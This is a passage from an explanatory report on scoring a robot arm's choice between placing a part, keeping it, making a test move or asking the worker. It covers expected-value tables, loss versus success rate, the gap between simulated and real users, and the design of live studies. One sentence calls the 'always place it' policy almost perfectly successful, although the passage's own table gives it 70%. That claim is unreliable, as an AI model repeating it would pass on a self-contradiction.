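The right tray is worth 1. The wrong tray is worth 0.6 if the worker can move the part, and −6 if it ruins the batch. Keeping hold of the part is worth 0.5, because somebody has to fetch the tray back later. The agent has these options:

| Option | Time needed | Chance that the evidence is right | Cost |
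|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the part | None | – | 0 |
| Place it in the likelier tray | 0.4 s | – | 0 |
| Watch the worker's hand, then decide | 1.5 s | 80% | 0.02 |
| Move slightly towards a tray, then decide | 1.8 s | 95% | 0.10 |
| Ask, then decide | 5 s | 100% | 0.15 |

After gathering evidence, the agent can place the part in either tray or keep it. Take the test move with a 90/10 split and an oven. The worker's reaction points to tray A 86% of the time, correctly in 85.5% of all runs and wrongly in 0.5%. The arm then places the part. In the other 14% it is too unsure to risk tray B, so it keeps the part. The expected value is

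0.855 × 1 + 0.005 × (−6) + 0.14 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.795

The same calculation for every option gives the best choice in each condition:

| Deadline | Can undo, 50/50 | Can undo, 90/10 | Cannot undo, 50/50 | Cannot undo, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Place it (0.80) | Place it (0.96) | Keep it (0.50) | Keep it (0.50) |
| 2 s | Watch (0.90) | Place it (0.96) | Test move (0.55) | Test move (0.80) |
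| 10 s | Watch (0.90) | Place it (0.96) | Ask (0.85) | Ask (0.85) |

Each of the five options is best in some situations. If the worker can undo a mistake and probably wants tray A, the arm should act at once, however much time it has. If a mistake would ruin a batch, the arm should keep the part when the deadline is short, make a test move when it is longer, and ask a question when it is longer still. With ten seconds, the arm could also combine options, but that would add almost nothing with these values.

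The agent's loss is the value of the best option minus the value of the one it chose. Four simple policies, averaged over all twelve conditions, show why this is a better measure than success:

| Policy | Part in the right tray | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best option each time | 72% | 0 |
| Always ask | 33% | 0.28 |
| Always keep the part | 0% | 0.29 |
| Always place it at once | 70% | 0.90 |

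The reckless policy has an almost perfect success rate but by far the highest loss, because its mistakes include ruined batches. The policy that always asks also does badly, because the reply comes too late in two thirds of the conditions.

Scoring the agent's choice also takes fewer runs than scoring the outcome. When the split is 50/50 and a mistake ruins the batch, a guess is worth either 1 or −6. Researchers who averaged those outcomes would need about 4,700 runs to estimate the value of guessing to within 0.1. If they score the choice, they need only enough runs to see what the agent usually does.

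The scores depend on the values the researchers choose. If the penalty for asking a question were 0.08 instead of 0.15, asking would also be best when the agent has ten seconds, the split is 50/50 and a mistake can be undone. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values and put most weight on choices that are bad under all of them.

### Simulated users who answer too quickly and too well

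Developers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users, but these can make asking for clarification look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran the same 165 tasks with 451 real people and with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real people. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with humans, and the simulated users also gave more positive feedback. A more capable language model did not necessarily make a simulated user more realistic.

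In the tray example, small errors in the simulation would change which option is best:

- If the simulated worker answers instantly, asking appears to be best with a two-second deadline whenever a mistake would ruin the batch. A real worker's answer would arrive three seconds too late.
- If real workers answer wrongly one time in twenty, the value of asking with ten seconds and a 50/50 split falls from 0.85 to 0.50 when a mistake would ruin the batch. The test move, at 0.55, is then better.
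- If one worker in five takes more than ten seconds to reply, asking is worth 0.75, which is less than the test move with a 90/10 split.

The problem is worse in training, because the agent adapts to whatever the simulated user rewards. An agent whose simulated users always reply will never learn what to do when a user ignores it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's later work with people. It cites evidence that language models told to play a user are poor substitutes for real users, and describes attempts to train them on human conversations instead.

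Developers can make simulated users more demanding by drawing their reply times from recordings of real people, including wrong and half-finished answers, and having some users say nothing. They should also reserve one kind of simulated user for testing, to check that the agent hasn't merely learned the habits of the ones it trained with.

### What live studies must add

Only tests with real people can show how long people take to answer and how often they answer wrongly when rushed. Wu and colleagues' study measured total time, but its participants spent about 28 minutes on a conversation and had no urgent decision to make. A live version of the tray test should record when the worker notices the question, when the reply begins and when the agent has understood it. It should also count a missing reply as a result instead of dropping that run.

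Live studies also need to last long enough for people to adapt. Workers may start to answer yes to every question automatically, exploit an arm that always waits, or learn to point more clearly. Researchers could run the same test on the first day and after a month, and check how the agent's loss and the workers' error rate have changed.

The stakes are harder to reproduce, because nobody should risk a hand or a real batch of parts for an experiment. Researchers can use soft dummy parts, slow the robot arm down or deduct pay for each mistake. Participants may still be calmer than in a real emergency, so a company should begin using the agent where mistakes can be undone and compare its results with predictions based on the test.

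Finally, a live study should include a comparison group whose agent uses a fixed default, such as a robot arm that waits for a button press. If workers with the trained agent finish no more parts than this group, the training was not worth the effort, even if the agent asks excellent questions.
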